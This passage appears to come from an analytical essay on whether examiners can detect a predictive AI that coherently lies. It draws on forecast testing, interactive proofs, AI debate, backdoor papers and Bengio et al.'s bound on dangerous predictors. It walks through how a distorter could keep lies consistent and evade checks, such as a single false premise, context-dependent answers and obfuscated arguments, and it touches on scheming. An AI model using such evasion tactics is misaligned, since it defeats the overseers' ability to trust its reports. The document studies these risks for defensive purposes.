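It also requires a function that is random self-reducible, which *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) defines as one whose value at any input can be worked out quickly from its values at random inputs. Multiplication has this property, including multiplication of matrices and polynomials, but most functions that people want a neural network to learn are not known to have it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) examines whether similar methods could remove backdoors, planted behaviors that affect only particular inputs, from trained models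 without first detecting them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptographic methods to show that efficient testing from outside cannot find some planted behaviors, so no efficient questioning strategy can work in every case.

### Rebuilding an answer about the dam

Probability provides some equations of its own. If the distorter shades only its direct answer about the overflow to 5%, the examiner can still rebuild the honest 16.4% from the answers about the gate. The alarm provides another route, since the chance of an overflow is 39.2% if the alarm sounds and 6.2% if it doesn't:

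P(O) = 0.31 × 0.392 + 0.69 × 0.062 = 0.164.

The footpath provides a third. Its overall chance of closing depends on the chance of an overflow, so the examiner can work backwards:

P(O) = (0.1894 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.164.

The distorter has to alter at least one answer in each of the three routes to block them all. The first two are fairly easy to block because their questions mention an overflow. For the footpath, the natural answer to alter is the overall chance that it closes, but nothing in that question indicates that it concerns the dam. The distorter could instead give a false answer about how an overflow affects the path, but the park service may have records of that.

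Events only weakly related to the overflow are much less useful for rebuilding the answer. Suppose the dam owner's share price has a 54% chance of falling tomorrow if the reservoir overflows and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The examiner would have to divide by a difference of only four percentage points, so an error of one point in the overall chance of a fall would move the rebuilt estimate by 25 points. For the footpath, the same error would move it by only 1.2 points. The examiner can therefore rebuild the answer only from the few events that depend strongly on an overflow, even though almost everything may be slightly related to one.

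The examiner can also use a closer counterpart to adding and subtracting r. Suppose a second dam has a 10% chance of overflowing, and the examiner asks how likely an overflow is at a dam chosen by coin toss from the two. The honest answer is the average, 13.2%. Doubling it and subtracting 10% gives 16.4% for the first dam. The examiner can repeat this with any other dam. But the question has to identify the first dam, so a distorter that recognizes it can answer 7.5% and stay consistent with its lie. The random number in the arithmetic example hides the input completely, but questions in ordinary language rarely hide what they are about, so the distorter has a chance to adjust its answer.

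Repetition is less effective for the same kind of reason. Each random r gives an attempt whose errors are independent of the others, so a vote over enough attempts can make the final error as small as we like. But the routes to an overflow share errors. For example, a predictor that misunderstands how gates fail will probably be wrong about the gate, the alarm and the water level together. An examiner who averaged a dozen such routes might still be several points off and so miss a small lie.

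Ordinary knowledge has some redundancy, but less than arithmetic, and the amount varies greatly between subjects. A flood has familiar causes and leaves many traces, so there are several good ways to estimate its probability. For a new kind of accident there may be only one or two, and the distorter could alter those individually.

The slow answers in the Scientist AI design use this redundancy by averaging over facts such as the state of the gate. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an answer can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion without breaking the consistency conditions among its own probabilities, because its rationale wouldn't support its conclusion. This is correct for a single explanation. To report 5%, the distorter has to falsify one of the steps, for instance by lowering the chance of a faulty gate to 6.25%.

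However, those conditions apply within one explanation at a time. The distorter could give 6.25% when the context mentions a campsite and 30% when a maintenance crew asks about the same gate. Each explanation would be consistent on its own, and statelessness wouldn't prevent the difference, because the contexts differ. The examiner can test for this by asking about the gate with and without the campsite in the context, since tents downstream don't affect whether a gate works. With current language models the result would be hard to interpret, because an irrelevant remark alone can increase contradictions, as it did in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

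## Does a liar need more computing power than its examiner?

An examiner will often have less computing power than the predictor it questions. Economists and computer scientists have studied several contests between a liar and an examiner with unequal computing power. They reach different conclusions, largely because they assume different things about what the liar knows and remembers.

### Forecasters who know nothing

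Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of rain every evening, and a tester who sees only the forecasts and the weather passes or fails him. A practical test must reach its verdict after a finite number of days and be very likely to pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass any such test with the same guaranteed chance of success as a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

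The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an adversary who controls the weather. If the forecaster knew the adversary's probabilities, he could announce them and pass. By the minimax theorem, a player who may choose at random loses nothing by committing to a strategy first, so some random method of choosing forecasts passes against every adversary. The randomness is essential. One common test, calibration, requires rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%, and likewise for other numbers. Against a forecaster with a fixed rule, the adversary could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep all other days dry. The adversary can't do this if he has to choose the weather before the forecaster randomly draws a forecast.

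The minimax theorem doesn't limit how long the forecaster's calculations can take. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving very hard problems.

In a 2006 version of the paper, Fortnow and Vohra begin with a tester who has somewhat more computing time than the forecaster. The tester computes a sequence of wet and dry days by choosing, for each day, the outcome the forecaster considers less likely. After 20 days, the forecaster has given the whole sequence a probability of at most one in a million. The test fails a forecaster only if this sequence occurs and he gave it a probability below, say, 5%. An expert who knows the true probabilities would fail less than 5% of the time, because he fails only when a sequence with a true probability below 5% occurs.

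Their second test runs quickly no matter how much computing power the forecaster has. It treats the weather as a code for a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and he gave them a probability below 5% after seeing the number. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must give at least 5% to the right factors of any number that comes up. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing possible factors at random with the probabilities he forecasts, and 60 draws would find the right ones about 95% of the time. Nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers with hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer, and many encryption systems depend on that difficulty.

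A third test is just as fast, but fooling it would require the ability to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, which includes all of NP. Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs need weather with a complicated pattern, though the factoring test only needs weather that encodes the product of two random large primes and then the primes themselves.

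These forecasters have to calculate so much because they lack knowledge that a distorter has. If the weather really did spell out factors, a distorter could pass the factoring test as easily as an honest predictor by giving its honest estimates. It could then distort one answer about the dam. Among 500 forecasts, lowering one from 16.4% to 5% changes the average by 0.02 percentage points, which is too small for any calibration test to detect. If the distorter lied about all 200 dams, the examiner would see about 33 overflows instead of the predicted ten, but only after the campsites had flooded. The examiner can search for contradictions before the outcome is known.

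The examiner of a predictor also has an advantage over these testers. Some economists have avoided Sandroni's result with tests that consider what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. Fortnow and Vohra note the objection that testers in practice don't have this information. But if a predictor accepts any context, the examiner can get it by asking, for example, for the chance of an overflow supposing that the alarm has sounded three nights running.

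Some knowledge of the subject also helps a tester. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) considers a tester who starts with her own probabilities for how the weather might behave. She can very probably tell an informed expert from an ignorant one by comparing how well her forecasts and the expert's fit the data. She may wrongly reject an informed expert when she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself, but then she has little need for an expert.

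### Liars who see only patterns

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) studies a liar who wants to pass an interview without fully understanding which answers the examiner will accept. Each applicant has a profile that the examiner can't verify. The examiner asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and accepts a list of answers only if an honest applicant with a suitable profile would give it.

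A liar's rank determines which patterns it detects in the accepted lists. A liar of rank 0 detects only when every accepted list gives the same answer to some question. A liar of rank 1 also detects when one answer determines another, and a liar of rank 2 also detects when two answers together determine a third. The liar then chooses at random from all the lists that fit the patterns it has detected.

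In one of their examples, the examiner wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. She could ask about each field directly. A liar of rank 1 would notice that anyone who denies an interest in one field must claim the other two, which is enough to pass every time. She could instead ask whether the applicant knows each of three books. There is one book for each pair of fields, and it appeals only to people interested in both. An acceptable scholar knows either exactly one of the books or all three. The answer about one book never determines the answer about another, so a liar of rank 1 can only guess. The examiner does better still if she adds four questions, one for each acceptable combination of interests, asking whether the applicant has exactly that combination.

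| Questionnaire | Rank 0 liar passes | Rank 1 liar passes | Rank 2 liar passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct questions | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three books | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Three books and four exact combinations | 3% | 33% | 100% |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for a liar of any fixed rank, the chance of success falls extremely fast as the number of acceptable profiles grows. The examiner chooses questions whose answers show no pattern that a liar of that rank can notice. The number of such questions can grow exponentially with the number of profiles, and each one doubles the number of possible answer lists. With 20 acceptable profiles and 40 such questions, at most 20 of the 2^40 lists are acceptable, so a guess has at most about a 1 in 55 billion chance of success.

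Extra questions can also help the liar. In another of their examples, with four acceptable profiles and three questions, a liar of rank 1 passes three times in four. A fourth question that separates two of the acceptable profiles raises his chance to four in five, because it creates another acceptable list.

A distorter with a local patch resembles this liar if it can recognize only simple links between answers. But Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that the liar can't reason backwards from the accepted answers to the kind of person who would give them. They say that if he could, he would probably work out which profiles are acceptable and answer as if he had one of them. A predictor that answers questions in a supposed context can do this by supposing that an inspector has passed the gate and calculating the rest. A complicated questionnaire therefore won't confuse it unless the calculation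 is too hard. Even without such reasoning, a liar whose rank is at least one less than the number of acceptable profiles passes every time.

### Liars who forget

Liars also have to remember what they said. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reports Sakama and his coauthors' conclusion that lies should be as weak as possible, because each lie limits what the liar can later say without contradicting himself. *Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021) analyzes what happens if liars forget what they said but truth-tellers remember.

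Suppose an investigator asks a suspect twice how innocent he is, on a scale from 0 (fully guilty) to 1 (fully innocent). The suspect wants the investigator's final estimate to be as high as possible, and contradictory answers bring it down to 0. If he lied the first time, he has to guess what he said. In the paper's 2019 manuscript, Jehiel assumes that the suspect knows how often suspects in general tell each lie, but not which suspects tell which lies.

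If suspects choose their answers without randomizing, either nobody lies or all the liars tell the same lie. A single common lie is safe because a liar who has forgotten his answer can assume that he gave that one. For example, suppose there are 11 equally likely levels of innocence, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the common lie is "fully innocent". Suspects at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 tell it, and everyone else tells the truth. The investigator knows this, so when a suspect claims full innocence she estimates his level at 0.32, the average of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. A suspect at 0.4 would get a lower estimate by telling the lie than by telling the truth.

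Lying nearly disappears with a finer scale. If there are 101 levels in steps of 0.01, only suspects at 0.12 or below lie, and claiming full innocence gets them an estimate of about 0.13. The estimate is this low because so few suspects are truly at level 1 that they barely raise the average. Jehiel proves that the investigator learns almost the whole truth as the steps become very small, even though she has no direct way to detect a lie.

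A stateless predictor also forgets its answers, but unlike these suspects, it can work out what it said earlier by applying the same rule to the same question. Jehiel also considers a suspect who can do this because he knows how his lie depends on his guilt. A suspect at 0.2 can always claim 0.8, and a suspect at 0.3 can always claim 0.7. Each remembers his true level and can recover his lie from it. If every suspect below 0.5 does this and all levels are equally likely, the investigator's estimate is 0.5 whatever she hears, and the second question doesn't help her.

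Jehiel also considers a more detailed lie, with two numbers that add up to the suspect's level of innocence. A liar remembers the total but forgets the two parts. If the investigator varies the order of her questions and chooses at random which part to ask about again, liars are limited to a single common lie, as before. If she always asks again about the same part, more kinds of lying become possible. Repeating a question is useless against a stateless predictor, but varying which linked question comes next still helps.

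### Prices that no fast trader can beat

A trader who bets against a predictor's answers is also an examiner. With enough computing time, a predictor can protect itself from every fast trader. Garrabrant and colleagues' inductive coherence was a step towards this, although one round of its calculations may take exponential time or longer.

Scott Garrabrant and four coauthors later proposed a stronger standard called logical induction. Each day the predictor sets prices for tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, while a separate program gradually proves more statements. A trader exploits the predictor if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. The predictor is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

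Garrabrant and his coauthors gave an algorithm that meets this standard. It simulates a growing list of traders, limits the losses each can run up, and searches for prices at which their combined bets can't make money. It therefore needs far more computing time than the traders it simulates. An honest predictor needs this extra time too, so lying isn't the reason for it.

A distorter can also have the same protection. Garrabrant and his coauthors prove that if a logical inductor's prices are conditioned on an extra statement, traders who treat that statement as proved cannot exploit the new prices either. Suppose a program simulates the dam, and the distorter assumes that no set of readings makes the program print "overflow". The assumption may be false, but if only one set of readings in 2^100 produces an overflow, nobody is likely to find it. Until someone does, the distorter's prices are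 as consistent as an honest predictor's.

A trader who doubts the premise has one good bet. The distorter treats the premise as certain, so its tickets against the premise are free. The trader can collect one every day with no possible loss and an ever larger possible gain, so the distorter is exploitable by the original standard. If the distorter gave the premise a probability of 99% instead, each ticket would cost one cent, and a trader with $100 could buy only 10,000 of them. In either case, the trader wins nothing until someone refutes the premise.

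### Checking a stronger predictor

For some claims, an examiner can catch a liar even if the liar has unlimited computing power. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak examiner through a series of questions and answers. The puzzle from the earlier discussion of hard inference has 30 coins as its unknowns and seven solutions among about a billion outcomes. An honest prover that has counted the solutions can convince an examiner that there are seven, even if the examiner couldn't count them.

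The examiner first turns the puzzle into a polynomial that equals 1 at every solution and 0 at every other outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The polynomial also accepts other numbers, which lets the examiner catch a liar. The prover has to give a formula g(x) for the polynomial's total over all outcomes of the other 29 coins when the first coin is set to x. The examiner checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed number of solutions.

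Suppose the true formula is 3 + x, so the first coin is tails in three solutions and heads in four. A liar who claims eight solutions can't give this formula, because three and four add up to seven. He might give 3 + 2x instead. The examiner then picks a random value of x, say 50. The liar's formula gives 103 and the true one gives 53, so the liar has to defend 103 in a second round about the second coin. Two different straight lines agree in at most one place, and more complicated formulas agree in only a few, so the liar's formula is very unlikely to match the true one at a random x. After 30 rounds every coin has a value, and the examiner can calculate the last number directly from the puzzle.

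The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable. If the prime is about 10^12 and each formula contains no power of x above the tenth, the liar's chance of escaping is at most 30 × 10/10^12, or three in ten billion. More computing power doesn't help him, because he must give each formula before he learns the examiner's next number. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed this method, and Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. Fortnow and Vohra's third forecasting test uses Shamir's version.

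An examiner can check still more with several provers who can't communicate, like a detective who questions suspects in separate rooms. Suppose a prover falsely claims that three colors are enough to color a map so that no neighboring regions match. A single prover who remembers the conversation can name two different colors each time the examiner asks about two neighbors. Separated provers have to agree on a coloring beforehand, and any coloring fails on at least one border. If the map has 200 borders and the examiner checks one at random 2,000 times, the chance that the provers are never caught is at most about 1 in 23,000.

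A stateless predictor is in the same position as the separated provers if the examiner asks about each region in a separate context. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved, partly by using self-correction, that an examiner can verify claims with exponentially long proofs by questioning separated provers. The examiner can verify the same claims by querying a fixed table of answers. With a single prover who remembers the conversation, the examiner can verify only claims in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is a smaller class. So a liar can't make up for being stateless with extra computing power.

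However, these methods apply only to claims that a calculation can settle, and no calculation from agreed premises settles whether the reservoir will overflow tonight. The closest claim they can handle is that the tables in the dam's network imply a 16.4% chance of overflow. A predictor could prove this to a weak examiner even if the network had thousands of events. But a distorter using the gate lie could prove just as rigorously that its own tables imply a 5% chance. The examiner would then have to dispute the 6.25% chance of a faulty gate, which requires evidence about gates.

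### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems could check one another by debating in front of a weaker judge. In one version, the first debater supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. The second picks one it considers false, and the first has to split that one again. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge follows only one branch of an argument that might be far too long to read.

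This works if the honest debater can find the false branch. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater might prevent the honest debater from finding it by using an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains an error neither side can locate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater argues that no integer from 2 up to the number's square root divides it, and splits this range into lower and upper halves.

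The honest debater can show with a fast test that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the halves contains a factor. But the test doesn't show which half, and finding out might take as much work as factoring the number. The honest debater therefore has to guess each time the dishonest debater halves the range. After about 1,000 halvings, its chance of having guessed right every time is about 1 in 2^1000. If it guesses wrong even once, it disputes a true claim and loses. In this case the judge could run the fast test too, but many subjects have no such test.

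The dishonest debater doesn't know the factor either, so lying takes it very little computing power, but the honest debater needs an enormous amount. This is the reverse of the factoring test for forecasters, where the difficulty of factoring protects the tester.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. The second debater, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step. It gives each step a probability, and the first debater, the prover, has to pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the prime-number example, the estimator could give each half a 50% chance of containing the factor. To gain from challenging this, the prover would have to know something about where the factor is, so the liar is again the one facing the hard problem. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors prove that, under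 certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

The main condition is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in the estimates. Suppose an honest prover offers a correct argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion gets only 37%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover has no single error worth challenging. To convince the judge, it would need an argument that still convinces despite small errors in the estimates for its steps, and nobody knows whether every important truth has one.

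A weak examiner of a predictor may need a strong assistant that gains by exposing the lie. An assistant with the dam's records and about as much computing power as the distorter could challenge a 6.25% estimate for a faulty gate as too low. But the examiner still needs some way to settle the last step, such as inspecting the gate. If the false premise concerns something that nobody can inspect, the assistant can argue that the premise is improbable but can't prove it false.

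### Data, computing power and the honest baseline

If the examiner had the predictor's data, the same prior weights and at least as much computing power, it could calculate 16.4% itself and see that 5% was wrong, without looking for contradictions. But then it would hardly need the predictor. Without the data, even unlimited computing power wouldn't expose a coherent lie that agrees with every pinned fact.

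Between these extremes, an examiner with more computing power can ask more questions and check larger groups of answers together. This helps much more against a local patch than against a false world model.

The amount of computation a distorter needs depends on how much an honest predictor needs, regardless of how much the examiner has. If its budget is fixed, a distorter that lies by using three honest estimates might lose some accuracy. For example, if it had to divide 10,000 simulated nights equally among the three estimates, each would get about 3,300, and the typical error in its estimate for the overflow would rise from about 0.4 percentage points to about 0.6. An examiner could notice this slight loss of accuracy only by comparing the distorter's answers with an honest predictor's answers or with enough real outcomes.

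## Would training ever produce a distorter that stays coherent?

A distorter has to store its lie in the network's weights, and training has to find weights that contain it. A lie that follows from one premise takes up almost no space. A ten-word premise drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 156 bits, and the network can derive the false answers from it using its ordinary knowledge. Unrelated lies take up far more. The larger dam example has 2,125,764 questions, so each exception needs about 21 bits to identify the question and perhaps seven for the false probability. At that rate, 10,000 exceptions need 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, which a network with billions of weights could easily hold.

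### Lies that contradict what the system is sure of

Storage can become a problem if the premise contradicts something the system treats as certain. The system then has to choose which old beliefs to give up, a process logicians call belief revision.

Suppose a system believes that both gates at each of 30 dams are sound, and then has to accept that exactly one gate at each dam is faulty. If it gives up as few old beliefs as possible, it can treat either gate at each dam as the faulty one, which allows 2^30, or about a billion, possible revisions. A cautious system would believe only what all these revisions have in common, which is easy to store here because the new statement already expresses it.

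Other cases have no such shortcut. *The Size of a Revised Knowledge Base* (1999), by Marco Cadoli and three coauthors, compares the standard rules for revising beliefs. Some rules always give a result of manageable length, but with others, the shortest description of the revised beliefs can grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the old beliefs and the new statement. The proof assumes, as most theorists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger problem classes that starts with P and NP, doesn't collapse into one of its lower levels.

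A short lie is an easier case because several of the rules select the worlds nearest to the old beliefs, and so never change a fact that the new statement doesn't mention. If the statement mentions three facts, there are only eight combinations of changes to consider, so the result stays short.

The system could also store its old beliefs and the new statement separately, and work out the revision whenever a question arrives. This always saves space but can take a lot of computation. *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) showed that, for most revision rules, answering from revised beliefs is probably harder than answering from ordinary ones. To show that a statement doesn't follow from ordinary beliefs, the system only needs to find one world that fits the beliefs and makes the statement false. With revised beliefs,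 it must also confirm that no smaller change to its beliefs would have accommodated the new statement, which can itself require a hard search.

A probabilistic predictor can usually avoid this difficulty. Bengio and colleagues keep the trained network's answers strictly between 0% and 100%, and a premise with even a small positive probability can be added to the context. The difficulty remains for lies that contradict something the predictor can deduce, such as denying that the dam overflowed when the sensor below it is wet.

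Amortized inference can't replace every long calculation, because the weights can't hold all the results. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if circuits of moderate size could solve every problem in NP, even if the circuits took unlimited time to design. A network that answered every inference question correctly would be such a circuit. An honest predictor therefore has to approximate too, and a distorter needs extra space only for its lie.

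### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Since storage rules out so little, the case against a coherent distorter depends on whether training would find one. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares the problem to Go. Suppose only one move in 100 is good, and a player needs 100 good moves to win. A random player would win with probability 10^−200, so picking out a winning strategy takes about 664 bits. Bengio measures agency by this number of bits. He argues that predictors biased toward a goal likewise fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

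Fornasiere and colleagues locate the danger in the middle of training. A randomly initialized network is unlikely to have a lasting goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices, and the ideal posterior has no goal. But the network might acquire one as it moves from its random start toward the ideal posterior.

Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance that training produces a coherent distorter at every stage of training. They choose a harm and ask how much the predictor's answers raise the harm's log-odds over the whole deployment, compared with releasing no answers. They call a predictor dangerous if the total increase exceeds a limit the designers set. This definition doesn't depend on goals, so it also covers predictors that are dangerous by accident.

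Because the guardrail stays in place throughout, a predictor can be dangerous only if it underestimates the harm often enough for the harmful sequence to get through, and each underestimate must fit the others and the cover story. Even honest answers could add up to too much risk. With a guardrail threshold of 1, ten answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass, but together could raise the risk from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the honest posterior stays within the limit.

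They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Most random networks are useless, so it would mean little to say that few of them are dangerous. The bands allow a comparison among predictors that are about equally accurate. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is

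probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The theorem holds because the predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance is at most one in a million. But if training could make them a billion times as common, the limit would be 1, and the theorem wouldn't rule out every trained predictor being dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated directly in practice, so the argument depends on their reasons for thinking that both are small.

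### Errors on a sphere

To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues consider an idealized band in which predictors form a sphere. A predictor's errors form an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The arrow's direction shows which answers are wrong, and its length represents the loss, so predictors with equal loss have arrows of equal length.

Suppose the harm depends on m of the d dimensions. The harm score is the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in those m dimensions, and it averages m/d if every direction is equally likely. For any v above that average, the chance of a score of at least v is no more than

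exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d)).

Take 10,000 dimensions, of which 20 matter for the harm, and call a predictor dangerous if its score is at least 0.1. The average score is 0.002, so a dangerous predictor has 50 times the average. Then

D = 0.1 × ln 50 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.998) = 0.2982,

and the bound is e^−1,491, or about one in 10^647. The score counts errors in both directions, although only underestimates of the harm would help it happen, so in this respect the calculation is cautious.

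The full version of the bound adds three corrections to the exponent, one for having several harmful patterns, one for random weights that don't spread evenly over the band, and one for accidental clues that lead training toward dangerous predictors. In this example, the corrections would have to total about 1,491 to cancel the result. Bengio and colleagues expect the corrections for patterns and clues to grow with the number of dimensions that matter for the harm, not the total number. The starting weights may even help, because a network whose estimates all start near 50% is some way from giving a harm a dangerously low probability.

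All of this is about how rare dangerous predictors are, which doesn't affect how fast they run. A predictor that training would find once in 10^647 attempts could still answer every question as quickly as an honest one.

### One premise behind many errors

The sphere treats errors on different questions as independent, but a small change to a network's weights can alter many answers together, just as the false belief about the clinician could cause all 10,000 errors in the mental-health example.

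Suppose a predictor's errors all come from 50 possible false premises, and only the one about the clinician affects the harm. The sphere then has 50 dimensions, and about one predictor in 40 would have a harm score of at least 0.1, instead of one in 10^647. Nobody knows how many independent sources of error a trained predictor would have, and the result depends almost entirely on that number.

Bengio and colleagues point to the same weakness in their caveat about flat directions, along which a predictor can change a great deal while its loss hardly changes. The exponent can collapse if the harmful errors lie in these directions, but if the loss penalizes those errors heavily, dangerous predictors may be even rarer than on the sphere.

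A single lie could easily leave the training loss almost unchanged. Suppose the loss on each question is the relative entropy of the honest estimate with respect to the predictor's answer. Lowering the stated chance of an overflow from 16.4% to 5% then adds 0.088 to the loss on that question. If questions about harm make up 1% of training and the lie affects one in 1,000 of those, the average loss rises by less than a millionth. Ordinary approximation errors might add 0.01 per question, over 10,000 times as much, so the distorter's loss would fall in the same range as an honest predictor's.

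In a training run of a billion questions, the lie would come up about 10,000 times, and each time the loss should still push the answer back toward the honest estimate. But training can't calculate that estimate exactly, and most questions about future harm have no recorded outcome to learn from. The correction would have to come from conflicts with the data and with other answers, and a coherent false premise would cause few of these if few records bear on it.

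Harms that need several unrelated false premises are much less likely to come about by accident. Without a reward for hiding risks, a false premise might be as likely to exaggerate a danger as to hide it. If a harm needed 20 separate premises to hide the danger, the chance that all 20 did so would then be about one in a million, even if they already concerned the right subjects. The argument from coordination is therefore strong for a plan that involves, say, banks, hospitals and power stations, but weak for a harm that a single misconception could make seem acceptable.

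### Why training might favor a distorter anyway

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after its answers. They formalize this using rearrangements of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, if a coin tossed tomorrow is fair, we can swap heads and tails in every possible world. Training is consequence-invariant if no such rearrangement changes how it treats predictors.

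They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's forecast of that chance whenever the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. A goal-directed predictor could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting 75% when the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% when it is to the right. But exchanging left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor would have to pull the marker just as strongly toward −5 on the other side of zero, and therefore can't steer it toward +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the marker toward 0, which stays in the same place when left and right are exchanged.

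Many real goals have no such mirror image. An overflow has a 16.4% chance of happening and an 83.6% chance of not happening, so no rearrangement can swap the two outcomes. Bengio and colleagues say that how strong the protection is depends on how many equally likely alternatives ordinary language can express, and they leave that question open. They also impose the condition on training, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes.

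Rewarding accuracy alone might also favor a system with goals. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that predicts best is likely to choose its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objects that developers normally fit predictors to past observations, whereas the argument starts from an advanced agent that already exists and has been told to predict. If the argument were right, low loss would itself be a sign of danger. The bound would be weak whether dangerous predictors were already common in the low-loss bands or became common through training.

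Bengio and colleagues expect even a goal-directed process inside the network to need a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare in every band. This rarity helps only if training doesn't favor the process that produces the pattern.

A similar dispute arose over *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed the Scientist AI. One participant in an online discussion argued that the distinction between the Scientist AI's training and reinforcement learning breaks down at high levels. Another replied that training is still more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes and the longer the time horizon.

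Developers could also undo the protection. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes an earlier version of the proposal for requiring that nobody build software around the trained system that gives it goals, a condition the system can't enforce. The rule against rewarding consequences has the same weakness. Suppose a company trains 1,000 predictors, tries them all out, and keeps the one that customers complain about least. This breaks the rule, and it can make the company up to 1,000 times as likely to choose a dangerous predictor. If one predictor in a million is dangerous, the chance could rise to one in a thousand, but if only one in 10^647 is, the chance remains negligible.

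If one of the conditions failed, that wouldn't prove the predictor is dangerous. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the conditions are sufficient for the guarantee but perhaps not necessary.

### Looking for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could refute their claim. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, sort them by loss, and search for dangerous ones, especially in the ranges of loss where training tends to end. If they found many, R_shell would be too large for the argument to hold.

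Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less than finding one. Even if 1,000 trained predictors were all safe, up to about 0.3% of all such predictors could still be dangerous. R_shell is also defined for random weights, and a random network almost never has a low loss, so researchers can't measure it just by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that can sample these rare low-loss networks.

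They also suggest testing C_bad by defining a harmless stand-in for danger and comparing predictors with the same loss. Researchers would check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss, reveals which predictors are dangerous. If it does, training may be favoring the dangerous ones by accident.

### Does training prefer simple or fast systems?

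The number of predictors with some property can be a poor guide to what training will produce. Suppose a network learns from 1,000 examples to sort 20-digit binary strings into two classes. There are 2^1,047,576 ways to classify the remaining strings, and nearly all of them are right only about half the time. Yet trained networks often do much better, because training tends to favor simple rules.

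Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used this point in 2024 to criticize a counting argument whose conclusion is the opposite of Bengio and colleagues'. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) had examined the argument, using "schemer" to mean a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A great many long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme, and relatively few goals are ones its developers want, so schemers might outnumber the alternatives. Carlsmith assumes that a system has goals and asks which ones, whereas Bengio and colleagues start with all predictors of equal loss, most of which presumably have no goal.

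If training favors simple systems, a distorter is at a disadvantage because it must store a lie in addition to everything an honest predictor stores. If each additional bit makes a system half as likely, a 156-bit premise would make the distorter about 10^47 times less likely than the honest predictor. But a predictor with information about mental-health services already has the concept of a clinician who reads replies. Picking out one concept from a million takes only 20 bits, which would make the distorter about a million times less likely. Carlsmith similarly doubts that simplicity favors some goals much more than others, since a capable system already represents many things it could aim for.

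In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered whether penalties for complexity or computation could make a system honest. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. People train a component called the reporter to answer their questions about the vault, using cases they understand.

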